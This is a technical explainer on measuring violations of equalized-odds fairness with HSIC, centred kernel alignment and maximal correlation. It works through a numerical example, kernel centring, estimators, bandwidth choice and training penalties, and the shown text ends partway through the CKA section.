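# Measuring violations of conditional independence for fairness with HSIC, kernel alignment and maximal correlation

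## Equalized odds as a statement about conditional independence

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for machine-learning models that predict an unknown outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the model's output (a yes/no decision or a score), and S is a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age. A model satisfies equalized odds when Ŷ is independent of S given Y, meaning that among people with the same true outcome, the output carries no information about the sensitive attribute.

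Few real predictors satisfy equalized odds exactly, so in practice researchers measure how far a predictor falls short. With two groups and a yes/no decision, they can subtract one group's error rates from the other's. This no longer works with a credit score, an age in years or several attributes at once, so researchers use general measures of statistical dependence, mainly the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation (HGR).

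### Independence, covariance and correlation

Two variables U and V are independent when knowing one tells you nothing about the other. In symbols, for every set A of values of U and every set B of values of V,

P(U ∈ A, V ∈ B) = P(U ∈ A) · P(V ∈ B).

Conditional independence given a third variable W is the same equation inside each slice of the population where W takes one value:

U and V are conditionally independent given W if P(U ∈ A, V ∈ B | W = w) = P(U ∈ A | W = w) · P(V ∈ B | W = w) for all measurable sets A and B and every w.

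Covariance is a cruder notion of dependence, defined as Cov(U, V) = E[(U − E[U])(V − E[V])], where E is the average. It is positive when U and V tend to be above their averages together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Its size depends on the units of U and V, so Pearson's correlation divides it by the two standard deviations, ρ(U, V) = Cov(U, V) / (σ_U σ_V), which gives a number between −1 and 1.

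Independent variables with finite variances have zero covariance, but the converse is false (Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues, 2025, *Notes on Kernel Methods*). *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard counterexample, in which U is uniform between −1 and 1 and V is its square. U determines V, yet their correlation is 0 because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half. If U and V each take only two values, however, zero covariance does imply independence, because the two means and the covariance determine the joint distribution.

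### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity, the simpler of the two criteria, requires Ŷ to be independent of S, with no conditioning on Y. For a yes/no decision and groups a and b, that means equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) restates two objections from earlier work. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages match. And if the true outcome Y is correlated with S, demographic parity rules out even the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y.

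Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, also called separation, as the alternative. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, because Ŷ = Y is constant once Y is fixed. The output may still differ between groups overall, but only to the extent that the true outcomes do.

With binary variables the definition turns into a comparison of error rates. Take all records with one value of Y, which together form a label class. (When Y is continuous, a label class is one bin of Y.) Independence inside the class Y = y means

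P(Ŷ = 1, S = s | Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) · P(S = s | Y = y).

Dividing both sides by P(S = s | Y = y) turns the left side into P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Y = y), the selection rate of group s within class y. The right side no longer contains s, so the rate must be the same in both groups. Conversely, if both groups have the same rate, that rate is the class average, and multiplying back recovers independence. Because Ŷ is binary, its selection rate determines its distribution. The selection rate is the true positive rate when y = 1 and the false positive rate when y = 0, so in the binary case equalized odds means that the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition on Y = 1.

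An auditor can check either criterion using only a list of the triples (Ŷ, Y, S), without the model or its input features. The labels Y may be biased, and no calculation on the triples will reveal that bias.

### A running example

An invented dataset has 400 records, 200 in each of two groups, a and b. Half of each group has Y = 1. The predictor has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in group a, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 in group b.

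| | Y = 1, selected | Y = 1, rejected | Y = 0, selected | Y = 0, rejected | All selected | All rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Group b | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 110 |

The predictor selects 90 of 200 people in each group, a rate of 0.45, so demographic parity holds exactly. It makes 30 mistakes in group a and 70 in group b. With S coded as 1 for group a and 0 for group b, the dependence in each label class is as follows.

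| | Rate in a | Rate in b | Gap (a − b) | Cov(Ŷ, S) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.218 |
| Y = 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| All records | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For two binary variables, the covariance is the gap multiplied by the shares of the two groups, here 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The gaps are equal but the correlations differ, because Pearson's formula divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables, and Ŷ has a smaller standard deviation when the overall selection rate is 0.2 than when it is 0.7.

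The zero in the last row comes from cancellation. If a share p of each group has Y = 1, the difference in selection rates is p times the true positive gap plus (1 − p) times the false positive gap, which here is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) treats both criteria as cases of parity within chosen segments of the population, and concludes that neither implies the other. Its best-known illustration segments by department instead of by outcome. In autumn 1973, Berkeley's graduate division admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. After adjustment for department, the data showed a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to the departments hardest to enter.

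Equalized odds can also hold without demographic parity. Suppose both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, but different shares p_a and p_b of people with Y = 1. Their selection rates then differ by (TPR − FPR) · (p_a − p_b). Both criteria can hold only if the groups have equal shares of positives, or if the predictor selects positives and negatives at the same rate, which makes it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses the relation between the two criteria in both directions.

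### Where rate gaps stop working

Toolkits reduce the table above to one number. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of two gaps, the highest minus the lowest true positive rate across groups and the highest minus the lowest false positive rate. It is 0.2 in the running example. This measure is hard to improve on for two groups and a binary decision, since it is easy to interpret and is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

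Most early work stayed with that case. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*, suggest that this was partly due to the investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, which treated race as either Black or white. But the definition covers variables of any type, including those with more than two values, such as age, income and skin tone. The usual workaround is to divide these variables into bins, which Liu and colleagues say causes threshold effects, sparse data and the loss of order.

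When a continuous attribute such as age is split into two groups, whether a predictor passes a test of equalized odds can depend on where the analyst puts the threshold. Suppose ages in the class Y = 1 are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and the predictor selects 80% of people between 30 and 50 but 60% of everyone else. With a threshold of 40, both groups have a selection rate of 0.7, so the gap is zero. With a threshold of 30, the rates are 0.6 and 0.73. In an experiment in *Fair Forests* (2017) on datasets with age as the protected attribute, a decision tree that protected age as a number was fairer at every possible age split than a tree that protected a single cut-off was at its own cut-off.

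More bins would reduce the threshold problem, but each bin would hold fewer records. Equalized odds already divides the records by label as well as by group, as *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) points out in comparing it with demographic parity. Suppose the 200 positives of the running example are divided into ten age bands of 20 people, and the true selection rate is 0.7 in every band, so there is no dependence. The highest and lowest observed rates will still typically differ by about 0.3 by chance, which is more than the real gap of 0.2 between groups a and b. If each exact age has only one record, every observed rate is 0 or 1, and the spread is 1 for almost any predictor.

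Binning also discards order. Selection rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 across four age bands rise steadily with age. If the same rates appear in the order 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the trend disappears, but the difference between the highest and lowest is still 0.3.

Equalized odds is also harder to check when the prediction is a score rather than a yes/no decision. If a score satisfies equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues note, so does every decision made by applying one threshold to it. But equality at one threshold does not guarantee equality at the others, and neither do equal averages. If everyone in group a scores 0.5, while half of group b scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the averages agree, but a threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from group a and half of group b. Equalized odds requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups among people with the same true outcome. *Separation-Utility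 Pareto Frontier* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for demographic parity: P(Ŷ ∈ A | S = s) must be the same for all s, for every set of outputs A. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) studies a weaker condition, in which groups match only at a chosen list of thresholds. If a predictor's outputs lie on a grid, the whole distributions match once the list covers every grid point.

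The number of groups to compare grows quickly with the number of protected attributes. Liu and colleagues count nine protected classes in US federal law. If each had only two values, there would be 512 combinations, and 1,024 cells after the split by a binary label. Checking one attribute at a time avoids this growth but can miss disparities between combinations. Suppose there are two binary attributes with all four combinations equally common, and the predictor selects 80% of the people for whom the two attributes agree and 20% of the people for whom they differ. The selection rate is then 50% for both values of each attribute, even though the rates for some combinations differ by 60 percentage points. This is called fairness gerrymandering. Joint independence from all attributes implies independence from each one, but independence from each one does not imply joint independence.

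Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, observed that the common gaps are special cases of independence statements, so a measure of dependence can replace them without any thresholds. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) objects that an overall measure of dependence, unlike a rate gap, does not show which group is worse off.

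### Kernels, Gram matrices and centring

Covariance, which earlier work cited in *Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023) used as a training penalty, can be zero even when two variables are dependent. In the age example above, selection rises and then falls with age, so the correlation is zero, as it is for the squared variable. We can detect such dependence by computing covariances after transforming the variables, provided we use enough different transformations that at least one reveals any dependence. Kernels make it computationally practical to use that many.

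A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two data points are and acts as an inner product of their features:

k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩.

Here Φ is the feature map, which turns a data point into a list of features, possibly an infinite one. When x is a number, the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ has a single feature, x itself. The Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) has infinitely many, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For group membership, one can use a kernel that equals 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. A similarity score k has a feature map exactly when the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ. Any calculation that needs only the inner products of the features can then use k instead, so the features don't have to be written down.

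The Gram matrix K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between all pairs of n records. Covariance is calculated from deviations from the mean, so the features must be centred by subtracting their sample means. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, do this directly on the Gram matrix by subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix. The centred matrix is K_c = HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

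We can do the calculation by hand with three people aged 20, 40 and 60, coding age as S = 0, 1, 2. We choose σ for the Gaussian kernel so that people one step apart have similarity 0.5, which gives people two steps apart a similarity of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Each cell below holds one row of a matrix.

| Age | S | Linear K | Linear K, centred | Gaussian K | Gaussian K, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
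| 20 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0.5, 0.0625 | 0.528, −0.118, −0.410 |
| 40 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | −0.118, 0.236, −0.118 |
| 60 | 2 | 0, 2, 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.0625, 0.5, 1 | −0.410, −0.118, 0.528 |

The top right entry of the linear matrix is 0 × 2 = 0. Its row mean is 0, its column mean is 2 and the mean of the whole matrix is 1, so the centred value is 0 − 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. This equals the product of the two centred ages, −1 and 1. Every row of a centred matrix sums to zero.

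Suppose the predictor now selects only the 40-year-old, so that Ŷ = 0, 1, 0. The centred values of S are −1, 0, 1 and those of Ŷ are −1/3, 2/3, −1/3. Their products add up to zero, so the covariance is zero. The 40-year-old's row in the centred linear matrix is all zeros, so the prediction for that person has no effect on the covariance. The Gaussian matrix has other features, such as similarity to the 40-year-old, which is its middle column (0.5, 1, 0.5). This feature rises and falls exactly with Ŷ, and their covariance is 1/9.

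*Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) states that a dependence measure with linear kernels detects only linear relationships, while one with characteristic kernels, which can distinguish any two distributions, detects every kind of dependence given enough data. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic and also accepts vectors, so age, income and sex coded as a number can share one Gram matrix, whose size depends on the number of records, not attributes.

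HSIC, CKA and HGR differ in how they turn many covariances into one score. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between all features of Ŷ and all features of S. Its size depends on the kernels and on how much each variable varies, so a raw value is hard to interpret. CKA rescales HSIC to lie between 0 and 1. HGR is the strongest Pearson correlation that any transformation of Ŷ and any transformation of S can reach, and it also lies between 0 and 1. All three must be computed within each label class to measure violations of equalized odds. On the pooled records of the running example, all three are exactly zero because demographic parity holds, and the covariances of 0.05 and −0.05 appear only within the label classes.

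## Computing HSIC between predictions and the sensitive attribute

Suppose the kernel on Ŷ has features φ₁, φ₂, … and the kernel on S has features ψ₁, ψ₂, …. The covariances between them form a table C, whose entry in row p and column q is Cov(φ_p(Ŷ), ψ_q(S)). With linear kernels and two single numbers, C has one entry, the ordinary covariance of Ŷ and S. With Gaussian kernels it has infinitely many rows and columns, and mathematicians call it the cross-covariance operator. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, define C without listing any features. For any weighted sum f of the features of Ŷ and any weighted sum g of the features of S,

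⟨f, C g⟩ = Cov(f(Ŷ), g(S)).

HSIC, which dates from 2005, is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of C, meaning the sum of the squares of all its entries:

HSIC(Ŷ, S) = ‖C‖² = Σ_p Σ_q Cov(φ_p(Ŷ), ψ_q(S))².

Squaring stops positive and negative covariances from cancelling. The sum also equals the sum of the squared singular values of C, which is the form used in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026). The largest singular value is the largest covariance that any f and g of length 1 can reach. Gretton and colleagues note that if the kernels are rich enough, this value is zero only when Ŷ and S are independent. HSIC also includes the other singular values, so it grows when Ŷ and S are related in several ways.

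### Estimating HSIC from Gram matrices

Nobody can write down infinitely many features, but the sum of squares depends only on their inner products. Let Φ be a table with one row per record, holding the features of that record's Ŷ, and let Ψ be the same for S. The Gram matrices are then K = ΦΦᵀ and L = ΨΨᵀ. Multiplying by the centring matrix H subtracts the sample means, so the plug-in estimate of C is ΦᵀHΨ/n. The sum of the squared entries of any matrix A is tr(AᵀA), where tr adds up the diagonal. Since tr(AB) = tr(BA),

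‖ΦᵀHΨ/n‖² = tr(ΨᵀHΦΦᵀHΨ)/n² = tr(ΦΦᵀHΨΨᵀH)/n² = tr(KHLH)/n².

We centre both Gram matrices, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products and divide by n². The result is large when pairs of people with similar predictions also tend to have similar values of S. Some papers divide by (n − 1)² instead, including *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting* (Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, 2023). This makes the value 1% larger with 200 records and 7% larger with 32.

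This estimate tends to be too high, because the sum includes each record paired with itself, and every record resembles itself on both variables. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) gives the size of the bias as order 1/n and describes an unbiased alternative. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 be a column of ones. Then

HSIC_u = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

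The average of HSIC_u over repeated samples equals the true HSIC, so when the true HSIC is zero, some samples must give a negative estimate.

### What a value of zero guarantees

If Ŷ and S are independent, every entry of C is zero, whatever the kernels. The converse holds when each kernel is characteristic on its own variable. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) gives this as the usual condition. Earlier proofs required the product of the two kernels to be characteristic on pairs (Ŷ, S), but Gretton (2015) showed in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that this stronger condition is unnecessary.

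According to *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (2017), the simpler condition can fail when testing whether three or more variables are jointly independent. This doesn't affect an auditor who puts age, income and sex into one Gaussian kernel as a single vector, because there are still only two variables, Ŷ and S.

In the previous section's example, the predictor selects only the 40-year-old from three people aged 20, 40 and 60. The covariance between age and selection is zero, so HSIC with linear kernels is zero too. With the Gaussian kernel that section used for age, the entry-by-entry products add up to 0.236, and dividing by 3² gives an HSIC of 0.026.

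A linear kernel on Ŷ also loses information, because it captures only differences in the groups' mean predictions. In the earlier example where group a scores 0.5 and group b scores 0.2 or 0.8, both groups average 0.5, so HSIC is zero whatever kernel we use for S. With a Gaussian kernel (σ = 0.3) on Ŷ, a linear kernel on S and equal-sized groups coded 0 and 1, HSIC is 0.022.

| Kernel on Ŷ | Kernel on S | What HSIC = 0 guarantees |
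|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Ŷ and S have zero covariance |
| Linear | Characteristic | The average of Ŷ is the same at every value of S |
| Characteristic | Linear | The average of S is the same at every value of Ŷ |
| Characteristic | Characteristic | Ŷ and S are independent |

The four rows coincide when both variables are binary, because the average of a 0/1 variable determines its distribution. They also coincide when Ŷ is binary and S is categorical with three or more groups, provided S has one 0/1 column per group. Coding three racial groups as 0, 1 and 2 under a linear kernel would impose an order on them, and HSIC could be zero even when their selection rates differ.

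Kernels gain most over bins when there are several attributes at once. Gretton and colleagues generated pairs of vectors that were dependent but uncorrelated, and compared a test based on HSIC with one that divided the space into cells and counted records. When each vector had four components, the test with cells never detected the dependence, even with 2,048 records. The HSIC test generally detected strong dependence but was unreliable when the dependence was weak.

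### The running example inside one label class

In the running example, the covariance is 0.05 in the class Y = 1 and −0.05 in the class Y = 0. With linear kernels, the covariance is the only entry of C, so HSIC is its square, 0.0025, in both classes. Squaring removes the sign, so you cannot tell from HSIC that group a has the higher rate in one class and group b in the other.

The unbiased estimates are slightly lower, 0.00227 for Y = 1 and 0.00233 for Y = 0. If both groups in class Y = 1 had a selection rate of exactly 0.7, the trace estimate would be 0 and the unbiased estimate would be −0.00027.

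A Gaussian kernel changes the values, though the predictions stay the same. For a variable that is 0 or 1, the kernel takes only two values, 1 for two equal entries and κ = exp(−1/2σ²) for two different ones. We can therefore write it as

k(x, x′) = 1 − (1 − κ)(x − x′)².

Since x² = x for a 0/1 variable, (x − x′)² = x + x′ − 2xx′, and so

k(x, x′) = 1 − (1 − κ)x − (1 − κ)x′ + 2(1 − κ)xx′.

Centring removes the constant and every term that depends on only one of the two records. What remains is 2(1 − κ) times the centred linear kernel. Both Gram matrices contribute this factor, so with the same κ for Ŷ and S,

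HSIC = 4(1 − κ)² · Cov(Ŷ, S)².

| Kernel on both variables | κ | 4(1 − κ)² | HSIC in either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 0.0025 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 0.882 | 0.055 | 0.00014 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.00155 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.135 | 2.99 | 0.0075 |
| 1 if equal, 0 if different | 0 | 4 | 0.01 |

The gap in selection rates is 0.2 in every row, while HSIC varies by a factor of about 70. An HSIC of 0.0075 therefore indicates a worse violation than an HSIC of 0.0025 only if both calculations used the same kernels. Matching the kernel's name and σ is not enough, because papers define the Gaussian kernel differently. Gretton and colleagues write it as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance, without the 2 in the denominator, so σ = 1 gives 0.0040 instead of 0.00155. Pelegrina and colleagues use exp(−d²/n), which would give about 0.00000025 here, although they normalise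 the result before using it.

### Units, bandwidth and the median heuristic

For two binary variables, changing the bandwidth σ only multiplies HSIC by a constant, so any fixed σ ranks predictors in the same order. For a continuous score, σ also determines which differences between scores affect HSIC. In the score example, raising σ from 0.3 to 1 cuts HSIC from 0.022 to 0.00035. At σ = 1, the Gaussian kernel treats all scores between 0 and 1 as similar and behaves almost like a linear kernel, which cannot distinguish the two groups.

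A bandwidth that is too small causes the opposite problem. If σ is close to zero and no two people have exactly the same score, each person resembles only themselves, and K becomes the identity matrix. For 200 people in two equal groups coded 0 and 1, with a linear kernel on S, the trace estimate is then 0.00125 whether or not the scores depend on the group.

Units matter for the same reason. Recording age in months instead of years multiplies the covariance by 12 and linear-kernel HSIC by 144. A Gaussian kernel depends on distance divided by σ, so changing units has no effect if σ is rescaled by the same factor. If σ stays at 1, two people ten years apart have similarity 0.61 when age is in decades but almost zero when it is in years. With age in years, only people within about three years of each other have noticeable similarity.

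The usual remedy is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of records. Gretton and colleagues used it in their experiments. It removes the dependence on units, and in the score example it gives σ = 0.3. But it can fail on binary variables, which are common in fairness audits. In the class Y = 1 of the running example, the predictor selects 140 people and rejects 60, so the decisions differ in only 8,400 of the 19,900 pairs. The median distance is therefore 0, and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0 is undefined. For S, 10,000 pairs differ, just over half, so the median is 1, but if the groups had 110 and 90 members, only 9,900 pairs would differ and the median would be 0. Using the median of the nonzero distances avoids the problem and gives σ = 1 for any 0/1 variable. For categories, a kernel that equals 1 within a group and 0 otherwise needs no bandwidth.

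HSIC also depends on the spread of the predictions. If all of a regression model's predictions move halfway towards their mean, the ranking of people and the correlation with S stay the same, but linear-kernel HSIC falls to a quarter of its value. Normalised versions, which the next section covers, correct for this.

### HSIC as a training penalty

HSIC entered fairness research mainly as a penalty for violations of demographic parity. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, trained regression models to minimise

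prediction error + λ · (size of the weights) + μ · HSIC(Ŷ, S),

where μ sets how much accuracy the model gives up for independence. An earlier method by other researchers had used an estimate of mutual information as the penalty. That method had no exact solution and could handle only one sensitive variable at a time. HSIC with linear kernels removes both limits. For a model with a single input feature x, with all variables centred, the best weight is

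w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ + (μ/n²)(Σxᵢsᵢ)²).

Without the last term in the denominator, this is ordinary ridge regression. That term shrinks the weight more when x varies more strongly with S. With many features, the formula becomes a matrix inversion, which shrinks the weights along directions in feature space that covary with S.

Pérez-Suay and colleagues then put a kernel on the inputs, so that the model could be nonlinear, and another on S. In a synthetic test, their model had the same HSIC as an ordinary kernel regression without S as an input, but about 30% lower error. Their models also reached better trade-offs when S was an input. A model can use S to subtract its influence, which may otherwise enter the predictions through correlated features.

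The formula stays exact only because the predictions enter HSIC through a linear kernel. If f is the list of predictions, HSIC is then fᵀHLHf/n², which is quadratic in f, like the squared error. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019) explain in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* that this kernel limits the model to parity in expectation. For example, average predicted income may be the same for men and women while the variance is larger for one group, so the top 10% of predicted earners could all have the same gender.

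Li and colleagues also interpreted the penalty as a change to a Gaussian process prior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and using one as a prior expresses which functions are plausible before seeing the data. Minimising the squared error plus the HSIC penalty gives the most probable function under a modified prior. If the predictions originally have prior covariance K, the penalty changes it to (K⁻¹ + δHLH)⁻¹, where δ grows with the weight of the penalty. This makes functions that vary with S less plausible a priori. Under this interpretation, the modeller can choose settings such as kernel widths by how well the prior explains the data, instead of by repeated cross-validation.

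These penalties would not change the predictor in the running example, because its HSIC over the pooled records is already zero.

### HSIC in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers apply HSIC to more than final predictions. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) adds it to kernel partial least squares, a method that compresses the input features into a few components, and handles several sensitive attributes at once. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a normalised version to test whether rankings depend on protected attributes. *Obliviator* uses HSIC for concept erasure, which removes information about a chosen attribute from a model's internal representations.

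Linear kernels remain common. For example, the toolbox in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) has seven unfairness metrics, including HSIC with a linear kernel. The paper's method looks for models in which no group's performance can improve without harming another's, and selects the one that scores best on a fairness metric the user chooses.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, use both kinds of kernel, one for theory and one for training. Their method divides a neural network's embedding, the list of numbers it computes for each input, into a part that the classifier uses and a part that collects information about S. They prove that the largest distance between two groups' average outputs is at most

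c · B · √(K·d) · √HSIC,

where HSIC uses linear kernels, K is here the number of classes to predict, d is the number of embedding dimensions the classifier uses and B is its largest weight. The constant c can be as large as √2 divided by the share of the smallest group. This reflects how HSIC weights groups. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap, so a gap of 0.3 gives an HSIC about 28 times smaller if one group makes up 5% of the records than if the groups are equal in size. A small HSIC can therefore hide a large gap for a minority.

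In training, Shkabrii and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel because a linear one would miss nonlinear dependence. One of their baselines applies an HSIC penalty directly to the predictions. For each method, they report the setting with the smallest demographic parity gap among those that keep at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision (a measure of accuracy). The table gives these gaps in percentage points, with sex as the sensitive attribute. CelebA is a set of face photographs used to predict an attractiveness label, and Adult is a set of census records used to predict income.

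| Dataset | Model | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | No fairness penalty | 52.8 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| CelebA | HSIC on predictions | 23.9 | 11.6 | 81.3 |
| CelebA | FAIRSPLIT | 18.3 | 5.2 | 80.4 |
| Adult | No fairness penalty | 19.4 | 18.2 | 76.7 |
| Adult | HSIC on predictions | 1.9 | 31.1 | 73.0 |
| Adult | FAIRSPLIT | 1.0 | 8.3 | 72.9 |

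On Adult, the HSIC penalty on predictions almost eliminated the demographic parity gap but raised the equalized odds gap from 18.2 to 31.1 points. On CelebA, it reduced both gaps. An HSIC penalty that doesn't condition on Y can therefore either widen or narrow the equalized odds gap. Even FAIRSPLIT did not reach full independence, since a nonlinear classifier could still recover the sensitive attribute from the part of the embedding meant to be free of it.

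The choice of kernel matters less in some training experiments than in the running example. Shkabrii and colleagues found stable results across smooth kernels and a range of bandwidths. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), which tests a related kernel penalty on Adult, found a clearer effect when only the kernel changed. A Laplacian kernel gave the smallest fairness gaps with a small loss of accuracy, a Gaussian kernel gave larger gaps, and a polynomial kernel gave the largest. Part of such a difference may come from the effective weight of the penalty, since a kernel can multiply the penalty by a constant, as in the running example.

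Full independence may also be more than a user wants. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue that when the goal is equal average predictions, penalties that push towards independence can reduce accuracy even after the averages are equal. They instead penalise the variance of the average prediction across values of S, which they estimate with a second neural network. They report trade-offs that match or beat existing methods, including an HSIC penalty based on *Fair Kernel Learning*. With linear kernels, however, reducing that HSIC penalty to zero does not guarantee equal averages. For the three people aged 20, 40 and 60, the average predictions are 0, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.22, but linear-kernel HSIC is zero.

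## Rescaling HSIC: centred kernel alignment and its relatives

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) corrects for HSIC's dependence on units, spread and constant factors in the kernels. It divides HSIC by the geometric mean of each variable's HSIC with itself:

CKA(Ŷ, S) = HSIC(Ŷ, S) / √(HSIC(Ŷ, Ŷ) · HSIC(S, S)).

Pearson's correlation rescales covariance in the same way, since a variance is a variable's covariance with itself. For a sample, let ⟨A, B⟩ be the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices, and let ‖A‖ = √⟨A, A⟩. Then

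CKA = ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ / (‖K_c‖ · ‖L_c‖),

where K_c and L_c are the centred Gram matrices of Ŷ and S. The factors of 1/n² cancel, so it no longer matters whether a paper divides HSIC by n² or (n − 1)².

### Why CKA lies between 0 and 1

The upper limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |⟨A, B⟩| ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖, which holds for any two matrices of the same size. To prove it, we rescale A and B so that ‖A‖ = ‖B‖ = 1. Then ‖A − B‖² = 2 − 2⟨A, B⟩ cannot be negative, so ⟨A, B⟩ ≤ 1, and the same argument with −B gives ⟨A, B⟩ ≥ −1.

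Cortes and colleagues prove the lower limit by writing each centred Gram matrix as a feature matrix times its transpose. If K_c = UUᵀ and L_c = VVᵀ, then ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ = ‖UᵀV‖², which is never negative. CKA is 0 exactly when HSIC is 0, so what a zero implies still depends on the kernels. CKA is 1 only when one centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the other.

Multiplying either kernel by a positive constant leaves CKA unchanged. With linear kernels, adding a constant to a variable or changing its units also leaves CKA unchanged. If S is age, converting it from years to months multiplies HSIC(Ŷ, S) by 144 and HSIC(S, S) by 144², and the square root in the denominator makes the two effects cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, σ must be rescaled along with the units to keep CKA the same.

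### Why the kernels need centring

An earlier definition of alignment, from 2001, used the same ratio without centring. Cortes and colleagues wanted to predict which kernels would work well in a learning task by measuring how closely each kernel matched the labels, and they give an example in which the earlier definition fails. A fraction α of the points lie at (−1, 0) with label −1, the rest lie at (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel is x·x′ + 1. The inputs determine the labels, and centred alignment is 1 for any mix of the two classes. Uncentred alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which is only 0.707 when the classes are equal in size.

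They then compared alignment with accuracy across several kernels on five real datasets. On the splice classification dataset, alignment and accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without it, so kernels with higher uncentred alignment tended to be less accurate. The differences were smaller on the other four datasets, the largest being 0.96 with centring against 0.86 without.

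For a fairness audit, a more basic fault of the uncentred version is that it is not zero under independence. The table below uses linear kernels on the class Y = 1 of the running example. The last column shows the result if both groups had a rate of 0.7.

| Centring | Group a coded 1, b coded 0 | Group b coded 1, a coded 0 | Equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| Subtract each matrix's overall mean | 0.173 | −0.150 | 0 |
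| Subtract row and column means (CKA) | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |

Without centring, the score depends on which group the analyst codes as 1, and one coding makes an unfair predictor look better than a fair one. Cortes and colleagues also considered the version in the second row, which centres the kernel values instead of the features, but rejected it because it has no direct relation to linear prediction in feature space. Here the sign of that version's score changes with the coding.

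### The running example

With linear kernels, HSIC(Ŷ, S) is the squared covariance and HSIC(Ŷ, Ŷ) is the squared variance, so CKA is the squared Pearson correlation.

| | Gap (a − b) | HSIC | Variance of Ŷ | Variance of S | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| Y = 0 | −0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

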